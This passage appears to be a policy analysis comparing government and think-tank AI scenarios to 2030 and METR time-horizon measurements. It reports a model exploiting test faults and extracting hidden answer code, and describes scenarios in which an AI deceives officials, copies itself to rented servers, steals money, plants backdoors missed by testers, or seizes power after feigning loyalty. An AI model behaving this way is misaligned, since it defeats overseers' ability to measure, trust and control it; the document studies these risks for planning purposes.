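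In Take-Off, officials sign decisions they do not fully understand, drafted by a system that may be deceiving them. The agency might meet its eight-week target and report few errors, even though the checks no longer protect anyone.

The rule therefore works in one scenario, works conditionally in another and fails in three, either because there are too many claims or because the checks are too weak. Daily claims have a clear tipping point of 3,000. If they rise by 100 each month, and the agency needs nine months to recruit and train more officials, the trigger for recruiting is 3,000 − (9 × 100), or 2,100 claims a day. The minister could authorise the agency's director in advance to start recruiting at that point.

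The agency could measure the quality of the checks by slipping deliberately faulty drafts into the officials' work, and retrain the officials if they caught fewer than 90 percent of these drafts. This would be useful in all five scenarios and cost little. It would give the least protection in Take-Off, because an official who catches a colleague's planted error might still miss one hidden by a deceptive system.

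### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios to its own work, and the Government Office for Science presents the result as an example for other departments. The health department assumed high AI capability and saw the strategic question as how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It redefined access, security, adoption and cooperation to suit health and social care. Cooperation, for example, now includes whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it.

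The department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It looked at what each would mean for health services, social care, patients, staff and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, people from the AI industry and others to test whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

With three scenarios instead of five, the department could study each in more detail. It also avoided a debate about the speed of AI progress, which hospital managers cannot settle and may not need to. A hospital has to decide who is responsible for an AI diagnosis whether diagnostic systems arrive in 2028 or 2031.

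But the department could have kept Slow Burn and Open Frontier and raised their capability, because they also differ from the other scenarios in other ways. The department named adoption as an uncertainty, yet all three scenarios it kept score 4 or 5 for adoption. As the office wrote them, none has a health service that could buy excellent AI but cannot make it work with old computer systems. Slow Burn has public opposition that deters some health services from using AI. Open Frontier has frequent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and cheap open-weight models that a hospital could run itself to avoid depending on one supplier. Any of these could occur in a world with highly capable AI.

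The published account describes the method but names no policy that the department changed as a result. It is evidence that the scenarios can be adapted, but not yet that they improve decisions.

### Likelihoods, policy responses and thresholds

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. This is normal in scenario planning, but it leaves some decisions unresolved. Suppose the benefits agency could protect itself against Take-Off by keeping a complete manual process ready, at a cost of 50 million pounds a year. The stress test shows that this would help, but not whether it is worth the money, which depends on how likely Take-Off is.

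The report still makes judgements about likelihood. One of its main findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, which makes the Open Frontier scenario seem less likely. The health department made its own judgement when it set two scenarios aside. Giving rough probabilities, with reasons, would make such judgements easier to challenge.

The scenarios also assume that the British government takes no new action, so a department can test one proposal without separating its effects from those of other policies. But the Government Office for Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In Transformation Economy, for instance, ministers would probably respond to mass unemployment, and their response would change how many people claimed benefits.

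The office does not keep British policy entirely out of the scenarios, either. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. A ministry could not use this scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement, because Britain already seems to have joined. The scenarios also do not specify what powers and staff the state would need in each future.

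The lack of thresholds matters most for a government that wants to know when to act. The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure, but it does not supply indicators with threshold values. The scores cannot serve as indicators because nobody can observe adoption moving from 3 to 4. The 2023 set listed turning points that at least gave departments events to watch for, but the 2026 set does not list any.

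AI Scenarios 2030 includes some values that departments could use as thresholds. About one in four British firms used AI in early 2026, compared with around half in the Augmented Growth scenario and a majority in Transformation Economy. Open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed ones, but in Transformation Economy they are about 18 months behind, so a widening gap would suggest movement towards that scenario.

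The length of tasks that AI can complete is another candidate, but its timing depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI systems complete tasks that take a person a month or longer (at least 160 working hours). According to the office, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50 percent success rate was 12 hours in February 2026. It would reach 160 hours in spring 2028 at the doubling time of about seven months that the office cites. But the office's own figures imply faster growth, since the time horizon was only four minutes in March 2024 and has therefore doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours in early 2027.

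Both dates are earlier than 2029, when AI reaches this level in Transformation Economy. The office warns that the measurements come from structured software tasks and are weak evidence about messier work. A department should therefore not treat either date as the arrival of that scenario, but it could use them to decide when to start preparing.

### A lower bound that events have overtaken

The lower bound of a scenario set is the smallest amount of change it covers. In the 2026 set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lower bound for capability. In both, AI in 2030 helps with many scientific advances but remains limited in producing novel insights.

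Evidence against this already existed when the report appeared. In spring 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the model's proof used a method that no human had thought of.

Progress then accelerated. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how the company's model Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude failed but improved a longstanding result on a related problem. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported new results by OpenAI's model Astra in six areas, from group theory to cryptography. In the same article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said Claude's work showed that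 AI could do interesting research and not only solve the problems people gave it. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, AI may also have solved one of the six open problems that carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the equations for how fluids move.

The office could reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train AI on mathematics more easily than on work where success is a matter of judgement. The office expects AI to outperform experts in checkable fields even in the slow scenarios. A proof about prime numbers does not show that AI can choose the right experiment for a cancer laboratory, so the lower bound may still hold for much of science.

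It no longer holds for mathematics, where a proof by a new method is plainly a novel insight. The office's descriptions support this reading. In the slow scenarios, the office lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of fields where AI outperforms experts. It lists mathematics only in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In this one field, AI in 2026 had already passed the level the slow scenarios describe for 2030.

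The 2023 scenarios aged in a similar way. In one of them, AI Disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that involve several steps of reasoning. By February 2026, real systems could complete half of all software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

When a lower bound is too low, policies look more robust than they are. Suppose a research council awards grants to mathematicians on the assumption that AI will help with calculations while people supply the new ideas. That policy would pass a stress test in two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, even though its central assumption had already failed.

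The office can keep these scenarios. AI progress could still slow down, and low adoption, public opposition and a market crash are possible even if AI is very good at proving theorems. But a slowdown would start from a higher level of capability. A safer lower bound would assume that AI in 2030 can do exactly what it had demonstrably done by publication. The scenario would then be about how far organisations adopt existing AI.

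The office could also commit to rewriting a scenario within three months if AI does something that the scenario rules out for 2030. It took almost two and a half years to replace the set dated January 2024. Under this rule, the office would have had to rewrite Slow Burn and Open Frontier by the end of 2026 because of the September results.

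## The OECD's four AI trajectories and international policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its own AI scenarios on 3 February 2026, four months before the new British set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, deals almost entirely with what AI systems will be able to do. It covers jobs, adoption and relations between states, which fill much of the British scenarios, only as things that could speed up or slow down the technology. At a meeting in March 2025, the OECD's expert group on AI futures planned to study how AI might evolve first and its effects on particular sectors afterwards (OECD, 2025).

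### Four scenarios and eight variants

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, extrapolated trends in test results, and revised the scenarios after the expert group commented. They used evidence available up to October 2025. Each scenario describes mid-2030 and comes with a historical parallel.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI levels off soon after 2025, much as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. Systems handle short, clearly defined tasks but need detailed instructions and checking. In Progress Slows, advances become rarer, as antibiotic discoveries did once researchers had found the easy ones. Systems complete well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, AI improves steadily, much as the power of computer chips kept doubling. Systems carry out many month-long professional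 tasks on a computer, within bounds that people set. In Progress Accelerates, AI improves at an increasing rate, much as the cost of DNA sequencing fell ever faster between 2000 and 2020. AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its plans when circumstances change.

The paper assigns no probabilities. The experts expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

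To make the scenarios comparable, the paper scores each from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, which the OECD developed with more than 50 outside experts. A score of 5 means roughly human ability. Metacognition, the least familiar indicator, is a system's ability to judge its own reasoning and identify gaps in its knowledge.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
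| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The main scenarios assume that the different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. The eight variants, two for each scenario, relax that assumption. AI as a Narrow Tool adds one point for problem solving to Progress Stalls, and Simple AI Agents adds one for metacognition. Simple Robots and Socially-Limited AI vary Progress Slows in robotics and social interaction. Forgetful AI is Progress Continues without a good way of learning after training, which also lowers the scores for problem solving and social interaction.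 Digital-Only AI is Progress Continues with poor vision and clumsy robots. The last two variants extend Progress Accelerates. AGI reaches human level on all nine indicators, and superintelligence exceeds human level on seven.

For some ministries, the variants are more useful than the main scenarios. A ministry that plans home care for elderly people could compare Progress Continues with Digital-Only AI, because the two differ mainly in whether machines can work in the physical world.

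The scores are too coarse to serve as signposts. Progress Stalls describes the systems of 2025 but has the same scores as late 2024, even though AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in between. Either a year of rapid progress was too small to change the scores, or nobody had rescored the systems. The OECD intends to track progress through systematic updates. Until it does, a government cannot tell from the indicators which trajectory AI is following.

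### Arguments for and against each scenario

The paper gives evidence for and against each scenario. A stall is plausible because making models larger may be bringing smaller gains. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per word of output as an updated version of GPT-4o, yet users did not prefer it. Evidence against a stall includes the more efficient methods that researchers kept finding between 2012 and 2023, which halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

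Progress could continue at its present rate if developers can keep enlarging their training runs. By 2030 a single run could plausibly use 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It might draw 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of what all American data centres use now, and electricity would begin to limit further growth around then.

Acceleration depends partly on how much AI helps to build better AI. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, coding assistants made developers 26 percent faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 percent slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up.

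A government could watch these inputs as well as test results. A cut in data-centre spending, for example, would be an early sign of the Progress Slows scenario.

### What "a month" means

The paper also expresses each scenario as a time horizon. This measure comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, mostly by timing them. They then let a model attempt each task several times and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

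chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon at 50 percent success, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 26 minutes at 80 percent. These two values make β about 0.83, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 26 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

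In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. August 2025 to the end of 2030 is 64 months, or 9.1 doublings. At 80 percent success that gives:

26 minutes × 2^(64 ÷ 7) ≈ 14,700 minutes ≈ 245 hours

This is about six weeks of full-time work, somewhat more than the month the scenario describes. By mid-2030, the scenario's actual date, the same calculation gives 135 hours, or a little over three weeks. "Roughly a month" is therefore a fair summary if it refers to working time.

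But the paper's own figures count time around the clock. For software tasks at 50 percent success, it projects a horizon of 24 days in mid-2030, meaning 24 days of 24 hours, or 72 ordinary working days. The paper stops extrapolating at one month because it assumes that the measure breaks down there. It counts that month as 730 hours, while the British scenarios count a month as 160. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would take 15 months to get from the British month to the OECD's. Two governments could therefore agree that a policy must change when AI can do "a month of work" and mean dates more than a year apart.

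The other scenarios alter the growth rate. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10 percent less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary, but it strongly affects the timing. The scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30 percent, in 2034 at 3 percent, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Because doublings that take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on can never total more than 70 months, the formula's horizon becomes infinite in mid-2031. The formula can illustrate rapid acceleration for a few years, but it can't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

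### The time horizon as a signpost

A government could compare new measurements with these curves to see which scenario it is approaching. The first comparison suggests very fast progress. The paper's annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so 217 is probably a slip. By coincidence, it is close to the 214 minutes that METR estimated in January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026).

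The 12-hour horizon of February 2026, which the British scenarios also cite, belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 217 minutes, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in six months, or once every 3.5 months, twice as fast as Progress Continues assumes. Starting from 137 minutes, the doubling time appears to be 2.5 months, but that compares results from two different sets of tasks.

The measurement is much less certain than the arithmetic. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure is right, the doubling time could be anywhere from six weeks to a year. A planner who put those two doubling times into the trigger formula from flood planning would get useless results.

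The uncertainty arises partly because only 31 of METR's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the times for the rest, and METR (2026) calculated in March that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. It also found that excluding tasks available online reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, which would put the doubling time near six months. METR now warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

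Models have also begun to cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the testers discard those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

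These limits matter because the OECD's scenarios stay close together at first. The table applies the paper's growth rates to METR's revised starting point of 214 minutes in August 2025, at a 50 percent success rate.

| Scenario | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Progress Slows | 14 hours | 29 hours | 49 hours |
| Progress Continues | 17 hours | 57 hours | 187 hours |
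| Progress Accelerates | 20 hours | 103 hours | over 730 hours |

At the end of 2026, the time horizons in the slowest and fastest of the three scenarios with growth differ by only six hours, far less than the error in METR's estimates. By the end of 2027 the gaps are wide enough to matter, but all three horizons are above 16 hours, the most METR can measure reliably. The time horizon will not be a good way to tell the scenarios apart unless testers first build many more long tasks and time people on them.

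Results from real work offer a partial check. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its estimates of how long they take people resemble the times of a new employee who doesn't know the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The 50 percent horizon in this work was therefore probably no more than a few hours, even though Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Success also varied by the kind of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

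In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. Naam is right that they overstate it, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as in the Progress Continues trajectory. Naam's comparison uses an 80 percent success rate, at which improvement was slower. A government should probably use the higher success rate for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

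There is also direct evidence of acceleration from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though that estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled in one year, while the OECD's fastest scenario has the pace doubling in about three. However, the finding covers only one company, which removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

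Progress Stalls no longer describes a possible 2030. Its plateau for software tasks was about four hours on METR's old set of tasks and would be seven hours on the new one. It also limits AI to some university-level mathematics, a level that the results of 2026 far exceed. A plateau could still come later. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, and a government that wants to test its plans against a stall should use that scenario.

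### From the OECD to other international bodies

The OECD presents *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* as a contribution to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence for policymakers. The report series has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The OECD's trajectories can therefore reach governments that would not look for a working paper. Bengio and colleagues began publishing updates between the annual reports because the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

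The two documents are not independent, though. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Yoshua Bengio as one of their nine experts, and thank Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl for their input. Hobbs later advised the Government Office for Science on the British scenarios. Such overlap is normal in a small field and probably improved the work. But a minister who finds the same range of futures in three official documents should not count them as three separate confirmations, especially since the OECD and the British office both rely on METR's data.

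The second route is the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that now works within the OECD. Its delegates commented on the paper, which gave Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia a say although they do not belong to the OECD. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could bring a shared set of trajectories to countries outside the OECD and the partnership.

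Such bodies would also need scenarios about governance, which the OECD had sketched earlier. Its *Futures of Global AI Governance* (2024) arranges possible futures on a grid, with safety on one axis and inclusion on the other. A treaty might work well in a world that shares AI widely and fail in one where a few countries control it, even if AI has the same abilities in both. Negotiators would miss that difference if they used only the trajectories, but they would need the trajectories as well as the grid to judge whether the treaty would survive a sudden jump in capability. Combining the four corners of the grid with the four trajectories would give 16 cases, and negotiators could test a draft treaty against the plausible ones.

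### Limits for international use

The paper is a non-binding working paper, with a disclaimer in its first pages that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. A government can cite it in a negotiation but cannot claim that the other governments have accepted it.

The paper's evidence has also aged quickly, because its October 2025 cut-off excludes every model released in 2026. The paper has no schedule for revision. This matters more for an international baseline than for a national one, because a group of countries has to agree on new assumptions, while a single ministry can update its own.

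Separating capability from impact makes the scenarios easier to reuse, but leaves each country to work out most of the impacts itself. The paper does not estimate how many jobs a given level of AI would replace, or how an AI incident could escalate between states. Hobbs and colleagues also note that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption, so capability is only a loose guide to use. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the two British scenarios with opposite effects on jobs, would both fall under Progress Continues.

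Another weakness is the limited range of countries consulted. Of the nine experts interviewed, three worked in Britain and one each in Canada, Chile, Ireland, Japan, Sweden and the United States, all high-income countries. The paper's acknowledgements list nine delegations that commented: Brazil, Britain, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain and Türkiye. None of these delegations represents a low-income country or one in sub-Saharan Africa, and the list also omits the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

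A wider group might have changed the paper's contents. The paper acknowledges that AI reasons much less well in languages with little training data, yet it gives each scenario a single language score, based on the most capable systems. A score of 4 might be accurate for a tax office that works in English but badly wrong for a clinic whose patients speak Wolof. Governments that cannot afford the best models would also want to know what cheaper ones could do in each scenario, but the OECD scores only the most capable systems.

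### The case for a shared baseline

The paper recommends only preparing for the full range of trajectories and sets no thresholds. This restraint has advantages for an international body.

Countries can agree on a description of AI progress more easily than on a policy response. Suppose one country earns much of its income from call centres and another buys their services. Cheap AI would threaten the first country's income and save the second money, so they are unlikely to agree on a common policy. Both can still use the Progress Continues trajectory to consider when AI will be able to handle most calls. If they start from the same trajectory, their remaining disagreements are about interests, which they can bargain over. If each country wrote its own scenarios, negotiators could not easily tell a conflict of interest from a difference in assumptions about the technology.

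The paper's low status may also have reduced the pressure for consensus, which narrowed the climate panel's emissions scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues included both a plateau in AI progress and superintelligence, and a text that was binding on OECD members might have omitted one of them.

One objection to a baseline without thresholds is that it gives governments an excuse to wait, since a country can endorse all four trajectories and change nothing. An international body could partly answer this objection by agreeing on how to measure AI capabilities and leaving each state to decide its own response. One state might start to revise its labour law when AI completes 40-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate, and another might wait until AI completes 160-hour tasks at the same rate.

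The OECD is well placed to provide that measurement, but it would have to go beyond the present paper by stating all task lengths in working hours, publishing the values expected in each scenario for every year, and rescoring its indicators at least annually. Someone would also have to pay for long tasks in several languages and in work other than software, and for timing people doing them. Without these tasks, governments will keep comparing their scenarios with a test that becomes unreliable at task lengths of 16 hours.

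## Five European futures and the policies tested against them

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five AI scenarios. It later went further than the British government and the OECD by listing twenty policies that it considers robust for Europe in all five. Both are public, so anyone can check the policies against the scenarios.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

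The think tank worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Staff began with 25 factors that could change a major policy decision and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, usually with a numerical threshold. One question is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations.

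Nine such questions allow 2^9, or 512, combinations. Staff used morphological analysis to narrow them down, looking at two or three answers at a time. They removed some combinations because the answers contradicted each other. For instance, if one American developer is a year ahead of every rival, the American lead over China cannot be less than a year. They used judgement to remove others, such as an arms race in which AI does not automate AI research.

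The Centre for Future Generations also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it considered these worlds less relevant to policy, not unlikely. The omission biases later tests in favour of proposals to restrict open models, because the set has no world in which such models are both powerful and harmless.

Staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 experts in academia, civil society and government. The arms race storyline, for example, originally led to war. In response to the comments, staff added an ending in which the rivals settle into a standoff. The final set had five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank considered giving them probabilities but decided not to.

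The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts the five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. These variables help readers compare the finished scenarios, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places them on the two axes only approximately. A simple two-axis grid would have given four scenarios and no obvious place for Diplomacy, which depends on an accident and a treaty.

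| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, agents stay unreliable and small open models spread | A Bright Winter: AI becomes a cheap everyday tool | Decentralised Mayhem: hackers exploit a strong open model after researchers break its safeguards |
| Big AI | Three American companies control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI | The Agent Economy: growth and unemployment both rise | Silicon Blackmail: the companies force governments to weaken their laws |
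| Diplomacy | An AI system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses developers | Unstable Pause: the United States and China limit releases but keep developing |
| Arms Race | Both powers run secret state projects, and China steals American models | Hot War: they fight over Taiwan | Multipolar World: they agree a truce, which the EU helps to monitor |
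| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and surpasses human experts by about 2029 | The Cognitive Revolution: people are rich but have little control | Loss of Control: AI systems that only seemed loyal seize power |

Like the OECD's Progress Stalls, Plateau has already failed on its own timetable, because progress in that story has largely stalled by late 2026.

### The twenty policies

For *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations compiled more than forty candidate policies from the scenario work, other literature and an earlier report on Europe and AGI, which the think tank had written with RAND Europe and several universities. Seven employees independently scored each policy for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in each policy overall, and each picked a top ten. The think tank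 kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes.

The policies fall into three pillars: Build, Defend and Lead. Build has six policies for competitiveness, such as a single European capital market and special zones where data centres get permits quickly. Defend has seven for digital sovereignty, including AI-powered cyber defence and high-security data centres. Lead has seven for influence abroad, including more safety research and a "CERN for AI", a joint research institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

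The think tank gives each policy a verdict for every scenario, and none of the 100 verdicts is negative. One of the least favourable is "less relevant", given to the policy of making European industries indispensable to AI companies in the Take-off scenario. Under the think tank's rules, a policy is potentially controversial if three or more scorers see significant downsides in particular scenarios, but no published entry is flagged this way. Perhaps the harmful policies were all among the twenty or more that staff rejected. The think tank does not list the rejected policies or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scenarios eliminated any policies.

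The priorities are also less settled than the ratings suggest. The summary lists six very urgent policies. The conclusion also lists six, but replaces two of them, hiring AI experts and making models harder to misuse, with simpler digital rules and stronger leverage over chip supply. In their individual entries, both replacements are rated one step below very urgent.

The think tank scored the policies separately but warns governments not to pick and choose among them, because they depend on each other. For example, the CERN for AI needs computing power from the special zones. The think tank acknowledges in the annex that the scoring does not capture such dependencies. If a policy needs several others to work, its robustness is limited by how likely governments are to adopt those too.

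### Hiring experts

The full stories allow a stricter test than one-line verdicts. One recommendation is to hire technical experts into government at close to industry pay and give them real authority.

Experts in government could help a great deal in Plateau. Before the attacks in Decentralised Mayhem, officials dismiss a breakthrough at the leading company as an isolated success, but four months later a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good. Experts might have anticipated this. In A Bright Winter, they would mostly help public bodies buy and use ordinary tools.

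They would help less in Big AI. When the companies in Silicon Blackmail threaten to leave the European market, officials understand exactly what is happening but give in because the economy depends on the companies' systems. Recruitment is also difficult, since leading researchers can earn tens of millions in industry.

In Diplomacy, American government testers approve Nova for release without finding the backdoors it has planted in its developer's systems. In Unstable Pause, safety institutes outside America have experts but no access to the latest models, so they study older ones that may be too simple to deceive anyone.

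In the Multipolar World ending of Arms Race, the EU needs its own experts because its auditors have to understand what they inspect. In Hot War, experts would make little difference. In Take-off, European leaders know less than their American and Chinese counterparts and wrongly believe that Europe can catch up. Experts could correct that in 2026, but by late 2027 even the AI companies' researchers struggle to follow what their systems are doing.

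Hiring experts is probably a no-regret policy, because it costs little compared with a data centre and helps in some way in every scenario. But the Unstable Pause scenario suggests that the recommendation should also include a legal right to examine unreleased models.

### Streamlining digital rules

The Centre for Future Generations also wants the EU to clarify its main AI law, the AI Act, and its rules on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. The EU would merge overlapping duties and focus enforcement on the highest risks, while keeping important protections. The think tank rates this policy most valuable in the Big AI and Plateau scenarios.

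Yet Big AI also contains the strongest warning against streamlining. In Silicon Blackmail, the EU tries to strengthen data protection, the companies threaten to withdraw, and the EU waters down its proposal and presents the result as a victory. The think tank argues for streamlining partly because it would help Europe keep access to foreign AI systems, and officials in the story could defend their retreat on the same grounds.

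In Take-off, the EU has already tried something similar. By 2027 it has adopted a code of practice that is more lenient towards open models, as part of a broader effort to simplify its rules. AI-driven cyberattacks then increase, which Özcan and colleagues attribute to the spread of open models, many of them Chinese. The code may therefore have contributed little, but the EU has relaxed its rules for these models just as they become more dangerous.

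The results in the other scenarios are mixed. Clearer rules would help small firms adopt AI in A Bright Winter, but in Decentralised Mayhem governments eventually rush through bans on large open models. In Diplomacy, the Nova incident makes the public want more oversight, so a government that had cut too much oversight would have to rebuild it. In Arms Race, simpler rules would not have stopped the United States from threatening to withdraw its AI products after the president of the European Commission criticises the country in a speech.

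The recommendation looks robust partly because it covers only streamlining that keeps every important protection. Such streamlining is good in any scenario, but a government can only test a specific change. Suppose a company that sells diagnostic AI must send the same risk assessment to two regulators. Letting it send the assessment only once is close to no-regret. Ending its duty to report serious faults would also count as streamlining and save the company money, but in Take-off the authorities would lose an early warning.

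### Where the recommendations came from

Some of the twenty policies predate the scenarios. The case for a single capital market rests largely on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and would be much the same without any AI scenarios. The think tank had already published two pieces in favour of a CERN for AI before Özcan and colleagues included one in the Diplomacy scenario. There it runs safety research and allocates computing power, so testing the proposal against that scenario is partly circular.

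The scenarios better support hiring experts, since officials in several of them misjudge the technology. In its own analysis of the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations put deeper technical expertise first among the capabilities governments need.

Staff generally seem to have used the scenarios to filter ideas that came mostly from elsewhere. This is a legitimate use, but outsiders cannot judge how well the filtering worked without the list of rejected policies.

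None of the twenty policies has a trigger, which is reasonable for some of them. Permits for a European data centre can take more than 48 months, while the five stories diverge within about two years, so a government that waited to see which one was happening would build too late.

Rules for open models are different because governments can change them faster. In the think tank's scenarios, governments change them only after something has gone wrong. They ban the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations in Decentralised Mayhem, and more than 10^27 in Diplomacy. The nine original questions could have supplied thresholds in advance, such as a threefold speed-up in AI research. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which is still below that threshold, though the top of its range comes close.

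### Projections with probabilities

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes three projections for the next 36 months, which differ only in how fast AI improves. It gives Plateau a probability of 5 percent, Continued Pace 50 percent and Accelerated 45 percent. It bases these probabilities on four drivers: model design and training, the autonomy of agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It lists 19 no-regret measures for all three projections and 12 conditional measures to prepare for the two faster ones.

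Probabilities make the conditional measures easier to judge. A measure that helps in both faster projections has a 95 percent chance of being useful, so it is nearly as safe as a no-regret measure. One that helps only in Accelerated has a 45 percent chance. The labour ministry's retraining centre was worth building if its chance of being useful was above 40 percent, so if it helps only in Accelerated, the ministry should build it. If the probability of Accelerated were 35 percent, the ministry should not build it, and few forecasters could justify an estimate of 45 percent over one of 35.

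If a measure breaks even at a 50 percent probability of the Accelerated scenario, a government could also commit to starting it when the estimate passes that level. The appliedAI Institute lists breakthrough triggers for re-estimating its probabilities, and the faster pace METR found at Anthropic seems a good reason to raise the probability of Accelerated.

The institute treats the measures for Plateau as the minimum response in every case. That makes sense for faster public procurement, which now often takes 12 to 24 months for a large IT project. It is less convincing for retraining, because in the Take-off scenario governments retrain people for jobs that AI may be able to do within a year.

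The projections also leave out politics, such as whether there is a treaty or an arms race, so "no-regret" here means only that a measure is worth having at any speed of progress. A ministry could not use the projections to decide whether it needs a high-security data centre, because that depends heavily on how hostile the great powers are.

### What experts wanted and what they expected

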